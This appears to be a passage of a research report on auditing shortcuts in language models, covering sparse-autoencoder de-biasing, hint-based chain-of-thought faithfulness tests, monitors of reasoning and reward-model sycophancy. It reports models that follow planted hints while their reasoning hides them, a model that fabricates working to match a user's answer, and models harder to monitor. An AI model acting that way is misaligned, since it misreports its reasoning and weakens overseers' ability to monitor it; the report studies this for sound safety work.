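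Retraining is a demanding test because gender still predicted the training labels perfectly, so the classifier could learn from any remaining trace of it. In the packer and network audits, models that lost one shortcut soon learned another. Here, the classifier's predictions still matched gender close to 50% of the time, even though the researchers had removed only a few dozen features. Some information about gender may well have survived, but profession had become the easier signal to use.

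On Gemma, most of the gain in accuracy on profession came from retraining. Switching off 43 features removed the link between the classifier's predictions and gender, but accuracy on profession was still only 76.0%. The features probably carried some information about profession too, or switching them off produced activations that the old classifier couldn't classify well.

The keyword method is a fairly strong alternative to SHIFT. It scores each biography's similarity to 20 words, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on those 20 scores. A person has to choose the words, which requires knowing about the two professions but not about the shortcut. On Gemma, the keyword method did better than SHIFT before retraining but worse afterwards.

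Removing random features is a weak control if the researchers drew the 55 features from all of Pythia's dictionaries, because most were probably inactive on these biographies. Removing neurons with large effects is a better comparison, and on Gemma it increased the classifier's reliance on gender.

### Compared with a malware audit

Mohammed and Zhang also had to work out what their columns meant, but those columns existed before the audit began. SHIFT first needed a dictionary of the model's internal features. It then changed the model, whereas the malware researchers had changed the data.

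| Step | Packers | Event logs | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Strings, byte sequences and header fields | Counts of named events | Features that an autoencoder had learned |
| Source of the suspicion | An old worry among experts | SHAP values, and zeros that made no sense | Attribution, then a person reading each feature |
| Intervention | Different packers in training and test files | New recordings under other conditions | Features fixed at zero inside the model |
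| Independent check | Known packer and label for each lab file | Average counts before and after | Known gender and profession for each person |
| Accuracy | From near-perfect to 0.01–12.57% after the swap | From 100% to 85% after the new recordings | From 61.9% to 93.1% on balanced data |

The accuracies moved in different directions because the researchers measured them on different kinds of data. Gwak and colleagues' 100% came from data that still contained the shortcut, while Marks and colleagues tested on balanced biographies, on which the original classifier already did poorly. Someone with enough balanced biographies could simply train on them, and the last row of the results table shows how well that works. SHIFT is meant for cases where such data don't exist and can't be collected.

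Intervening on the model also avoids a problem with editing the text. Changing "she" to "he" can make a biography incoherent, whereas holding one feature at zero leaves the text intact. But the intervention may produce activations unlike any that a real text produces, which recreates the problem of impossible inputs inside the model.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error also remains in the model. Marks and colleagues kept it so that the intervention would measure the effect of removing a feature, not the damage from imperfect reconstruction. Any part of the shortcut in that error has no label, so a person reading features can't remove it.

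### A shortcut that deleting pronouns also removes

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task was too easy to show what sparse autoencoders can do, because most of the de-biasing came from a few features for particular words. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding layer, where the model hasn't yet combined each token with its neighbours. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group. Switching off the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

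In that case one might as well delete the words. In the post's experiment, a classifier trained on an early layer of Pythia, with pronouns and gendered titles removed from the training biographies, reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. The same deletion gave 86.5% on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, and 92.7% with another model's embeddings, slightly more than a classifier trained on balanced data.

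This is like deleting a column from a table, and it worked better here than deleting the compile timestamp did for Raff and Kapoor, probably because a short list of words carries so much of the gender information in these biographies. An auditor has to suspect gender before deleting pronouns, but can review SHIFT's list of features without suspecting it. However, an audit that scored the input words would have taken much less work and would very likely have ranked "she" and "he" near the top as well. Marks and colleagues didn't compare SHIFT with an audit of that kind.

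The post calls for tests of SHIFT on shortcuts that no list of words captures, such as a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) rating flattering answers above correct ones. It doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

### A benchmark that a perfect dictionary doesn't win

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders by replacing the person who read the features with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its agreement with human labels was only moderate, even after the researchers had adjusted its instructions on 60 examples: 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

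They also tried a version with no judge, which trains a second classifier to predict gender and switches off the features with the highest attribution to it. The score is

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

where the first two accuracies are those of the biased classifier after and before the removal, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is that of a classifier trained on the intended label. A score of 1 means that the removal recovers all the accuracy lost to the shortcut. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia, but only 0.30 on Gemma.

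*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ran eight tests, including this "spurious correlation removal" test, on more than 200 autoencoders. The Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did best at removing spurious correlations. On several of the eight tests, methods that use no autoencoder did better than any autoencoder.

The automatic version of SHIFT needs gender labels to choose the features. It therefore tests how cleanly a dictionary separates out a shortcut that somebody has already identified, which is narrower than what SHIFT was meant to do.

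Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the test is unreliable even for that purpose. He generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them, each with room for 4,096 features. He also built a perfect autoencoder from the first 4,096 true features. When the test switched off ten features, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. When it switched off 500, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

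One possible reason is that the test removes a fixed number of features. The perfect dictionary has a single feature for the artificial shortcut, so most of the other removals may destroy useful information. A worse dictionary that spreads the shortcut over many features loses less of that information.

The problem also appears on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Chanin trained four autoencoders on it. With 500 features turned off, their scores fell as training progressed. With ten turned off, two autoencoders' scores still fell. He recommends abandoning the benchmark, though studies such as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) continue to use it. The benchmark's flaws don't show that SHIFT fails, but they do mean that a high score is little evidence that a dictionary has isolated gender.

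### Do autoencoders beat simpler tools?

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computing power, so an auditor should ask what it adds to methods that need less. The usual comparison is with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise a concept from the model's activations. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes that used autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes when data were scarce, labels were noisy, or the test data differed from the training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results on a safety-relevant task in 2025 and gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

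*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and attributes some of the disagreement over autoencoder features to the choice of comparison. In classification, the features compared well with methods that used only the last token's activations, but in one study their advantage shrank when the other method could also use the rest of the text. The review also describes an attempt to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the use of autoencoder features may not account for the whole gap.

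Random baselines pose a more basic challenge. According to Chanin's summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries of random features matched trained ones on automatic labelling, probing and editing a model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite related work in which autoencoders for language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, got scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. An auditor therefore can't use these measures to tell whether a dictionary describes anything the model has learned. Marks and colleagues' random control doesn't resolve this, because they removed random features from a trained dictionary. A sharper control would be to build a dictionary of random directions and remove those with the largest effect on the classifier.

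Other results are more favourable to features. In a test of grammar, Marks and colleagues accounted for most of Pythia's performance with 100 features and error terms, while 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 features and 50,000 neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because the error terms are large and have no interpretation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) also found that features allow more selective removal of concepts than neurons do.

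Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to remove stereotypes about professions from Gemma-2-9B without making it worse at recognising demographic groups. The model has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Switching off features chosen by attribution reduced gender and race stereotypes and preserved name recognition. Features chosen by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education, so no single method of choosing features was best even within one model.

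### The case for finding unknown concepts

Defenders of sparse autoencoders object that comparing them with probes is the wrong test. A probe for gender needs examples labelled by gender, so somebody must already suspect that gender matters. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary lists candidate features before anyone suspects a particular one. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who are critical of much of the evidence, accept this point and cite Peng and colleagues (2025) for the view that a reusable set of features can support exploration even if it performs worse on predefined tasks. Auditors should take this argument seriously, since TCAV, the concept method in Adebayo and colleagues' study, also requires them to suspect a concept first.

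SHIFT is only partial evidence that people can find an unknown shortcut by reading a model's features. Its procedure never uses gender labels, and people could in principle read the 67 features without a hypothesis. But Marks and colleagues read the features themselves, after building a dataset in which gender was the shortcut. A blind test would give the features to people who didn't know what the shortcut was, or whether there was one.

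The features in this task were also easy to interpret, because most of the high-ranking ones were about gender and their examples were clear. There was little dispute about which features should count as irrelevant, though in other tasks there often is. An auditor of a large model would have to interpret many more features, some of them vague. Several redundant features can also represent the same shortcut, which can split the attribution among so many features that none ranks high.

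### Whether the dictionary contains the shortcut

All these experiments used models with at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than today's frontier models. No one has yet proved that a frontier model will have a separate feature for the shortcut an auditor needs to find.

In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the autoencoders had separate features for gender and profession because they were trained on general text, which includes plenty of female professors and some male nurses, unlike the classifier's training data, where gender and profession could not be told apart. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an autoencoder trained on text in which gender and profession go together might have a feature that combines them, and that removing this feature might not work on text where they don't. They cite a feature for refusing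 requests, found on chat data, that failed to carry over to web text.

An autoencoder can mix two concepts even when they are only partly correlated. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), where the true features were known, a positive correlation between two concepts caused the autoencoder to add some of one to the feature for the other, and a negative correlation caused it to subtract some instead. This matters for shortcuts because they are by definition correlated with the label.

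A feature can also miss some of the words it seems to represent. Karvonen and colleagues describe "absorption", in which a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5% because more specific features respond to those instead. A feature for female words could similarly miss a few names, and switching it off would not change the classifier's response to those names.

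Rare features may disappear when somebody rewords the text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts for GPT-2 and checked whether active features stayed active. Their autoencoders keep a fixed number of features per token. Raising this number from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%. Common features were much more stable. Pronouns are common, so the biographies were a favourable case, but an unusual trigger phrase might be a harder one.

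Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. An auditor who finds no feature for a shortcut in one autoencoder therefore can't conclude that the language model doesn't use that shortcut.

### Whether the label is right

If the shortcut does have a feature, the auditor still has to describe it correctly. Lee and colleagues give the example of a unit in a translation model that is active whenever a sentence mentions a male doctor. In text where all doctors are men and all men are doctors, the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the unit equally well. The model is biased if the unit responds to the profession and makes the translation masculine, but it is translating correctly if the unit responds to a man in the sentence. The auditor can distinguish the two cases only by testing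 the unit on sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

Large dictionaries have too many features for people to label, so language models write most of the descriptions and other language models grade them. In a common test, the grader sees short passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the description fits the marked tokens. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a shortcut in this test. For 500 features of GPT-2, the passages were 17 tokens long and usually had the feature's strongest response at the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever that token was marked, regardless of the description, gave a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had graded the descriptions.

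Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, because nobody had stored them. The shortcut was present in the data, but he found little sign that the graders used it, though only 16 items per grader could have revealed this. On passages cut at random places, which removed the clue, one grader's predictions of a feature's activity had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activity when the grader was given the real descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. So the descriptions did contain information, but a high score on the original test couldn't have shown that.

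A feature with a plausible label may also have no causal effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for features in one layer of GPT-2 that matched 83 concepts. Of the features that seemed to match, 14% had no causal effect, and a few features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

If switching off a feature changes the output as predicted, the feature affects the output, but this doesn't fully confirm its label. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by copying activity along one direction from one input to another. One part of that direction tracked the concept but didn't affect the output, while another part could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit therefore worked through a route that the unedited model didn't use.

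An auditor can check whether a feature is correctly labelled "female" by writing biographies of female engineers, male nurses and people whose gender the text never reveals, and predicting where the feature will be active. With an unfamiliar feature in a frontier model, the auditor first has to think of what else the feature might represent.

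## Hints in the prompt: what reasoning models use and what they say they use

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An auditor can read it without training a dictionary of features or working out what each feature means. If a model relies on a shortcut, its chain of thought may mention the shortcut. Researchers measure how often this happens by adding a hint to the prompt that points to one answer, checking whether the model switches to that answer, and then reading the chain of thought for any mention of the hint.

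Models tested in 2026 still follow such hints, and they differ widely in how often their reasoning mentions them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve models with downloadable weights. When a hint had changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication by the safety organisation Redwood Research, covers thirty models, some as recent as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All thirty sometimes followed wrong hints, and the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned doing so.

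### Asking the same question twice

The model gets each question once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If $x$ is the plain question, $x_h$ the hinted one, $h$ the hinted option and $\hat y$ the model's answer, the model has switched when

$$\hat y(x)\neq h\quad\text{and}\quad\hat y(x_h)=h$$

The two prompts are identical apart from the hint. If answers move to the hinted option much more often than to the other options, the hint must be the cause. Malware auditors use the same reasoning when they pack a harmless program and check whether the detector's verdict changes. Comparing the answers establishes whether the model relies on the hint, and it requires no access to the model's weights or internal activity. Unlike a shortcut planted in training data, a hint doesn't require a new training run, so outsiders can test commercial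 models this way.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports how often a model gave the answer suggested by a hint on 100 questions. The model gave that answer to 37 questions without the hint and to 95 with it. So it switched to the suggested answer on 58 of the 63 questions where a switch was possible, or 92%. The other 37 questions can't show whether the model relied on the hint, because it may have worked out the answer again or copied it.

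Suppose the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of the 58 switches, or 34%. Some of the switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because models choose their words partly at random and can answer differently when asked again. With four options, a random change can land on the hinted option or on either of two others. If 4 of the 5 resisting answers moved to those two, an average of 2 per option, then about 2 of the 58 switches were probably due to chance as well. Excluding those 2 raises the rate to 20 out of 56, or 36%.

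This correction assumes that random changes spread evenly over the options, but they don't when the hint is correct. A correct hint can only cause a switch on a question the model first got wrong, and the model often gets such a question right on a second attempt without the hint. In the Redwood replication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on about 15% of these questions and Claude Opus 4.1 on about 31%.

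The design also can't detect a hint's influence when the answer stays the same. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67 to 76% of cases. The hint may still have made some of those answers less certain.

### From answer positions to leaked answer keys

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they used suggested answers from a supposed expert, and worked examples in which the position of the right option followed a pattern. Position also misled the network that classified stars and moons. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which criticises how others have used the result, describes a comparison between similar cases that differ in a biasing feature. That feature affected the final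 answer but didn't appear in the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended the method to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| User's opinion | The user thinks the answer is X but is curious about the model's view |
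| Earlier answer | A scripted earlier reply in which the model seems to have chosen X |
| Visual pattern | Ten worked examples with a black square beside the right option, then a question with a square beside X |
| Metadata | A block of data about the question that lists X as the answer |
| Leaked grader | A few lines of code that accept only X |
| Unauthorised access | A message that the model has gained unauthorised access and that X is correct |

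According to Young's account of their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time when they had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes. Rewarding correct answers made the reasoning only modestly more faithful, and the improvement levelled off. When training increased the models' use of hints to earn reward, their reasoning mentioned this use less than 2% of the time. This result is the most worrying for an audit because a reward that depends only on the final answer can strengthen a shortcut without encouraging the model to mention it.

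### What the newer tests add

The Redwood replication found that all ten Claude models it tested still follow wrong hints, although the newer ones do so less often than the models Chen and colleagues tested. This contradicts Anthropic's 2025 system cards (the safety reports published with its models), which stated that newer Claude models used such hints much less and that the tests had become uninformative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has almost stopped giving in to the user's opinion, but it followed the black square on 24% of the questions where the square marked a wrong option, and the leaked grader influenced it far more than any other hint.

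All thirty models were also more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from questions the models could have answered correctly on a second attempt, but the gap was still 19 points after the replication removed them. A real shortcut usually gives the right answer, at least on the data the model learned from, and the reasoning is less likely to mention it when it does.

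The low figures for the GPT-5.6 models may understate how often these models mention the hint in their reasoning. OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions.

A larger problem is that researchers usually rely on another language model to judge whether a passage acknowledges the hint. In the Redwood replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and nobody has found out why. Claude Opus 4.8 also rated R1's reasoning as much more faithful than the older Claude 3 Opus did, although both judged the same transcripts. The older judge's result was close to the published 39%. Young cites an earlier study of his in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Differences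 of that size between models may therefore reflect the choice of judge more than the models' behavior.

Young's comparison of hints is more reliable because it uses the same procedure throughout. Each of the twelve models answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in about 29% of hinted runs. The reasoning acknowledged an earlier answer in 35.5% of cases and the user's opinion in 53.9%, the lowest rates among the six hints. By a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

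In all these tests the hint stands in the user's message or next to the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models …*, moved it to places where an AI agent would come across it, such as an email that a software tool has fetched. Their cues revealed a user's preference, for example a liberal or conservative outlook, either in a plain summary or in raw messages from which the model had to infer it. They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. If $F$ is the share of answers that match the preference and $V$ the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share that matches without any record is

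$$U=F(1-V)$$

For example, if $F$ = 0.5 and $V$ = 0.4, 30% of all answers would match the preference with no mention of it in the reasoning. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between tool and user cues ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close that gap.

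The evidence that a model used the cue is weaker here than in the multiple-choice tests. Answers matched the cue between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Each scenario comes with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match half of them. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model took no firm side without a cue, but that doesn't rule out coincidence. If cues in tool output influenced models less, more of the matches in that condition would be coincidences, and reasoning that left out the cue would be accurate in those cases.

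### Reasoning as an attribution that the model writes itself

Written reasoning resembles an attribution, since both present certain parts of the input as the reasons for the answer. The paired design lets us compare the two directly. Suppose a hint raises the probability of answer B from 0.10 to 0.85. If SHAP treats the hint as one feature and uses the plain question as its comparison, it attributes the whole 0.75 increase to the hint, because nothing else differs between the two prompts. If the written reasoning leaves out the hint and argues for B from chemistry, it in effect attributes that increase to chemistry.

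SHAP can misplace credit too. Its conditional version can give credit to columns the model ignores, but this error follows from a formula, so Mohseni and colleagues could calculate it in advance. Nobody has a formula for what a model will leave out of its reasoning, and the same model may mention a hint in one attempt and omit it in the next. Training can also change what the reasoning mentions while the model still uses the hint, whereas interventional SHAP values depend only on the inputs and outputs.

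Both methods have trouble when either of two reasons would be enough. In one transcript from the Redwood replication, DeepSeek-R1 works through a question on contract law, arrives at B, and notes that the metadata also gives B. Claude 3 Opus counted this as using the hint, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because the legal argument would have led to B anyway. However, the hint was correct, and the replication counted correct hints only on questions the model had got wrong without them, so R1 had missed this one. It might have reached B on a second attempt without the hint, but the wrong answer in the paired run is a reason to doubt that its legal argument was independent of the hint.

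Written reasoning is especially useful because it can reveal a shortcut no auditor has thought of. SHAP assigns scores to whatever pieces somebody has divided the input into, and a person then has to interpret the scores. A sentence such as "the user seems to want B" needs no interpretation, and an auditor can test it by changing the opinion the user states in the prompt. A mention of a shortcut is a very good lead, but the lack of a mention is poor evidence that the model used none.

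Parcalabescu and Frank developed a test called CC-SHAP, which Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* It computes attributions for the answer and for the reasoning and checks whether both depend on the same parts of the input. A mismatch is suspicious, but agreement doesn't show that the reasoning mentions the right cause, because reasoning can depend heavily on a hint without naming it.

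### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. They argue that any short account of a large computation has to leave things out, so reasoning that doesn't name the hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested this on three small models, where the usual method labelled at least 80% of the relevant cases unfaithful.

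One test replaced the model's reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using what it wrote. The answer changed in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Another test made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning, and often at least one step mattered to the answer. Both tests measure whether the text affects the answer, not whether it names the cause.

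Next they sampled the reasoning many times. When the hint came from a professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model's account is incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of attempts would also have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. They reply that if mentions were due to chance, more attempts would raise the figure similarly for every kind of hint, yet it barely rose for metadata and black squares. It would also barely rise if chance mentions of those hints were very rare, so this result doesn't rule out chance. Even if their interpretation is right, an auditor normally reads only one attempt and could miss a mention that appears in another.

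Their third experiment is the most informative. They separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the reasoning. Let $c$ be the reasoning written without the hint, $c_h$ the reasoning written with it, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\bigr],\qquad\text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\bigr]$$

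To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint from the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written in response to it. With the professor's hint, this reasoning still raised the probability of the hinted answer on every task and for all three small models, even though it never mentioned the professor. So the reasoning influenced the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on.

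That supports their claim that the reasoning helps produce the answer, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because the hint had changed the argument and a reader would see only an ordinary argument for the wrong option. The measurements also have a weakness, since the language model used to detect mentions of a hint in the reasoning had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on cases without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

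*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) takes the opposing view that a model's written reasoning isn't a sufficient explanation without further checks. It found that about a quarter of the papers it examined treat such reasoning as a way to interpret models. The two sides disagree less in practice than the titles suggest, since both recommend causal tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do well on one test of faithfulness may not improve its results on others.

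### When the model needs to write things down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a stronger case for reading the reasoning. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the chain of thought to mention it. If the hint takes several steps to decipher, the model has to write out some of them, and an auditor can read them.

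METR wrote 131 clues, ranging from plain answers to small puzzles. One was an email explaining that adding 4 to the solution of a brainteaser would give the target answer. To rule out lucky guesses, METR used difficult mathematics questions with whole-number answers instead of multiple choice, and kept only those that a model had failed all ten times. If the model then got one right with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

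In 21,272 runs with clues that the models had to work out in writing to use, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of deciphering it. Chen and colleagues used a stricter standard, which requires the reasoning to mention the clue, and the models did not reliably meet it even when the clues were difficult. METR also had a language model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the solver had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. At those rates, if one answer in a hundred used a clue, there would be about four false alarms for every clue use detected.

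The first result doesn't cover most of the shortcuts in this report. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to recognize a user's opinion, a gendered name or a professor's suggestion, and METR found that all three of the original hints it reused were trivial in this sense. The detector did well even on trivial clues, but the questions were too hard for the models to solve, so a correct answer without a valid derivation would have stood out. A detector would have less evidence on a question where every option has a plausible argument. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them.

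*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) shows that the effect of reasoning depends on the type of question. Its prompts suggested a wrong answer to questions that Tulu, an open model, otherwise got right. At the last stage of training, Tulu gave the suggested answer on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered immediately, but on only 1% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning reduced the rate only from 96% to 65%. Working through a sum gives the model its own answer to compare with the suggestion, but writing about a fact it only partly recalls may not. Tulu or a similar model reasoned and still gave the suggested answer on 109 knowledge questions. A keyword search for mentions of the suggestion flagged two of those pieces of reasoning, and neither referred to it.

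The range of tasks that require written reasoning may also be shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seems to need it less. When Astra reasons at length, most of the difference disappears, but in a few tests its reasoning is still less faithful and readable than Sol's. In two tests, Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the model is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. METR's argument may well remain correct, but it will apply to fewer shortcuts if models can do more without written reasoning.

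### A model that worked backwards from the user's answer

The paired design can show that a hint changed the answer but not how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a hint changes the answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a replacement for part of the model, built from 30 million features much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, whose points are active features and whose lines show how strongly each feature affects others and the output. They removed weak connections and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

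One problem required the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it couldn't do directly. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4. (The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.) The graph showed that the model had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, then presented it as a calculation of the cosine.

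Lindsey and colleagues checked this in the original model. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its written steps to reach the new one. For comparison, they used a problem that needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model taking the square root of 64, and the model reached the right result whatever the user suggested.

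Changing the suggested answer is a version of the paired design, and it would have revealed the reliance without a graph. The graph adds the intermediate step, where an auditor can see that the model computed the 0.8 from the hint rather than guessing a number and then adjusting it. Neither the written reasoning nor a count of switched answers could have shown this.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in these examples, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. They also treat attention, which moves information between words, as fixed, so the graph for the cosine problem can't show why the model took up the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues had a clear idea of what they would find when they chose that problem, and they acknowledge that an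 auditor's task would be harder without one.

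## Hidden preferences planted in a language model: auditing without knowing the target

To test how well auditors do when they don't know what to look for, researchers plant a hidden preference in a model and don't tell the auditors, who may be people or AI agents, what the preference is. The best-known test of this kind is based on reward model errors, a real source of shortcuts in language models.

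### How a reward model's errors spread

Developers train most chat models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score any answer, and further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If $r(Q,R)$ is the score of answer $R$ to question $Q$, the usual assumption is that people prefer $R_1$ to $R_2$ with probability

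$$P(R_1\succ R_2\mid Q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(Q,R_1)-r(Q,R_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

If people often chose the longer of two answers because it contained more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Length then stops being a sign of quality once a language model pads its answers. An attacker has to search for such a weakness in a malware detector, but training a language model against a reward model finds it automatically, because any feature that raises the score becomes more common in the language model's answers.

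In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five features of this kind: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

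A strong preference isn't always an error, though. The models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of comparisons, but people usually did too, and reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of these pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted these features in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The correlations that the models use, as shown by the rewritten pairs, were therefore present in their training data. A fairly small imbalance may be enough to teach a reward model a shortcut.

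In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested agreement with the user with the same paired design that researchers use for hints. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest, then added the user's suggestion to the question.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
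| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Every model could find the right answer without help, so the first column should be 0% and the second 100%. DeBERTa got many answers wrong even when the user suggested the right one, so part of its 63.3% may come from confusion over the added text rather than deference. Confusion doesn't explain the result for AllenAI's model, which almost always followed a right suggestion and followed a wrong one more than half the time.

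*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared such scores on questions that contained a misconception. Each question had 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score, so training on these scores would reward a language model for repeating the user's mistake.

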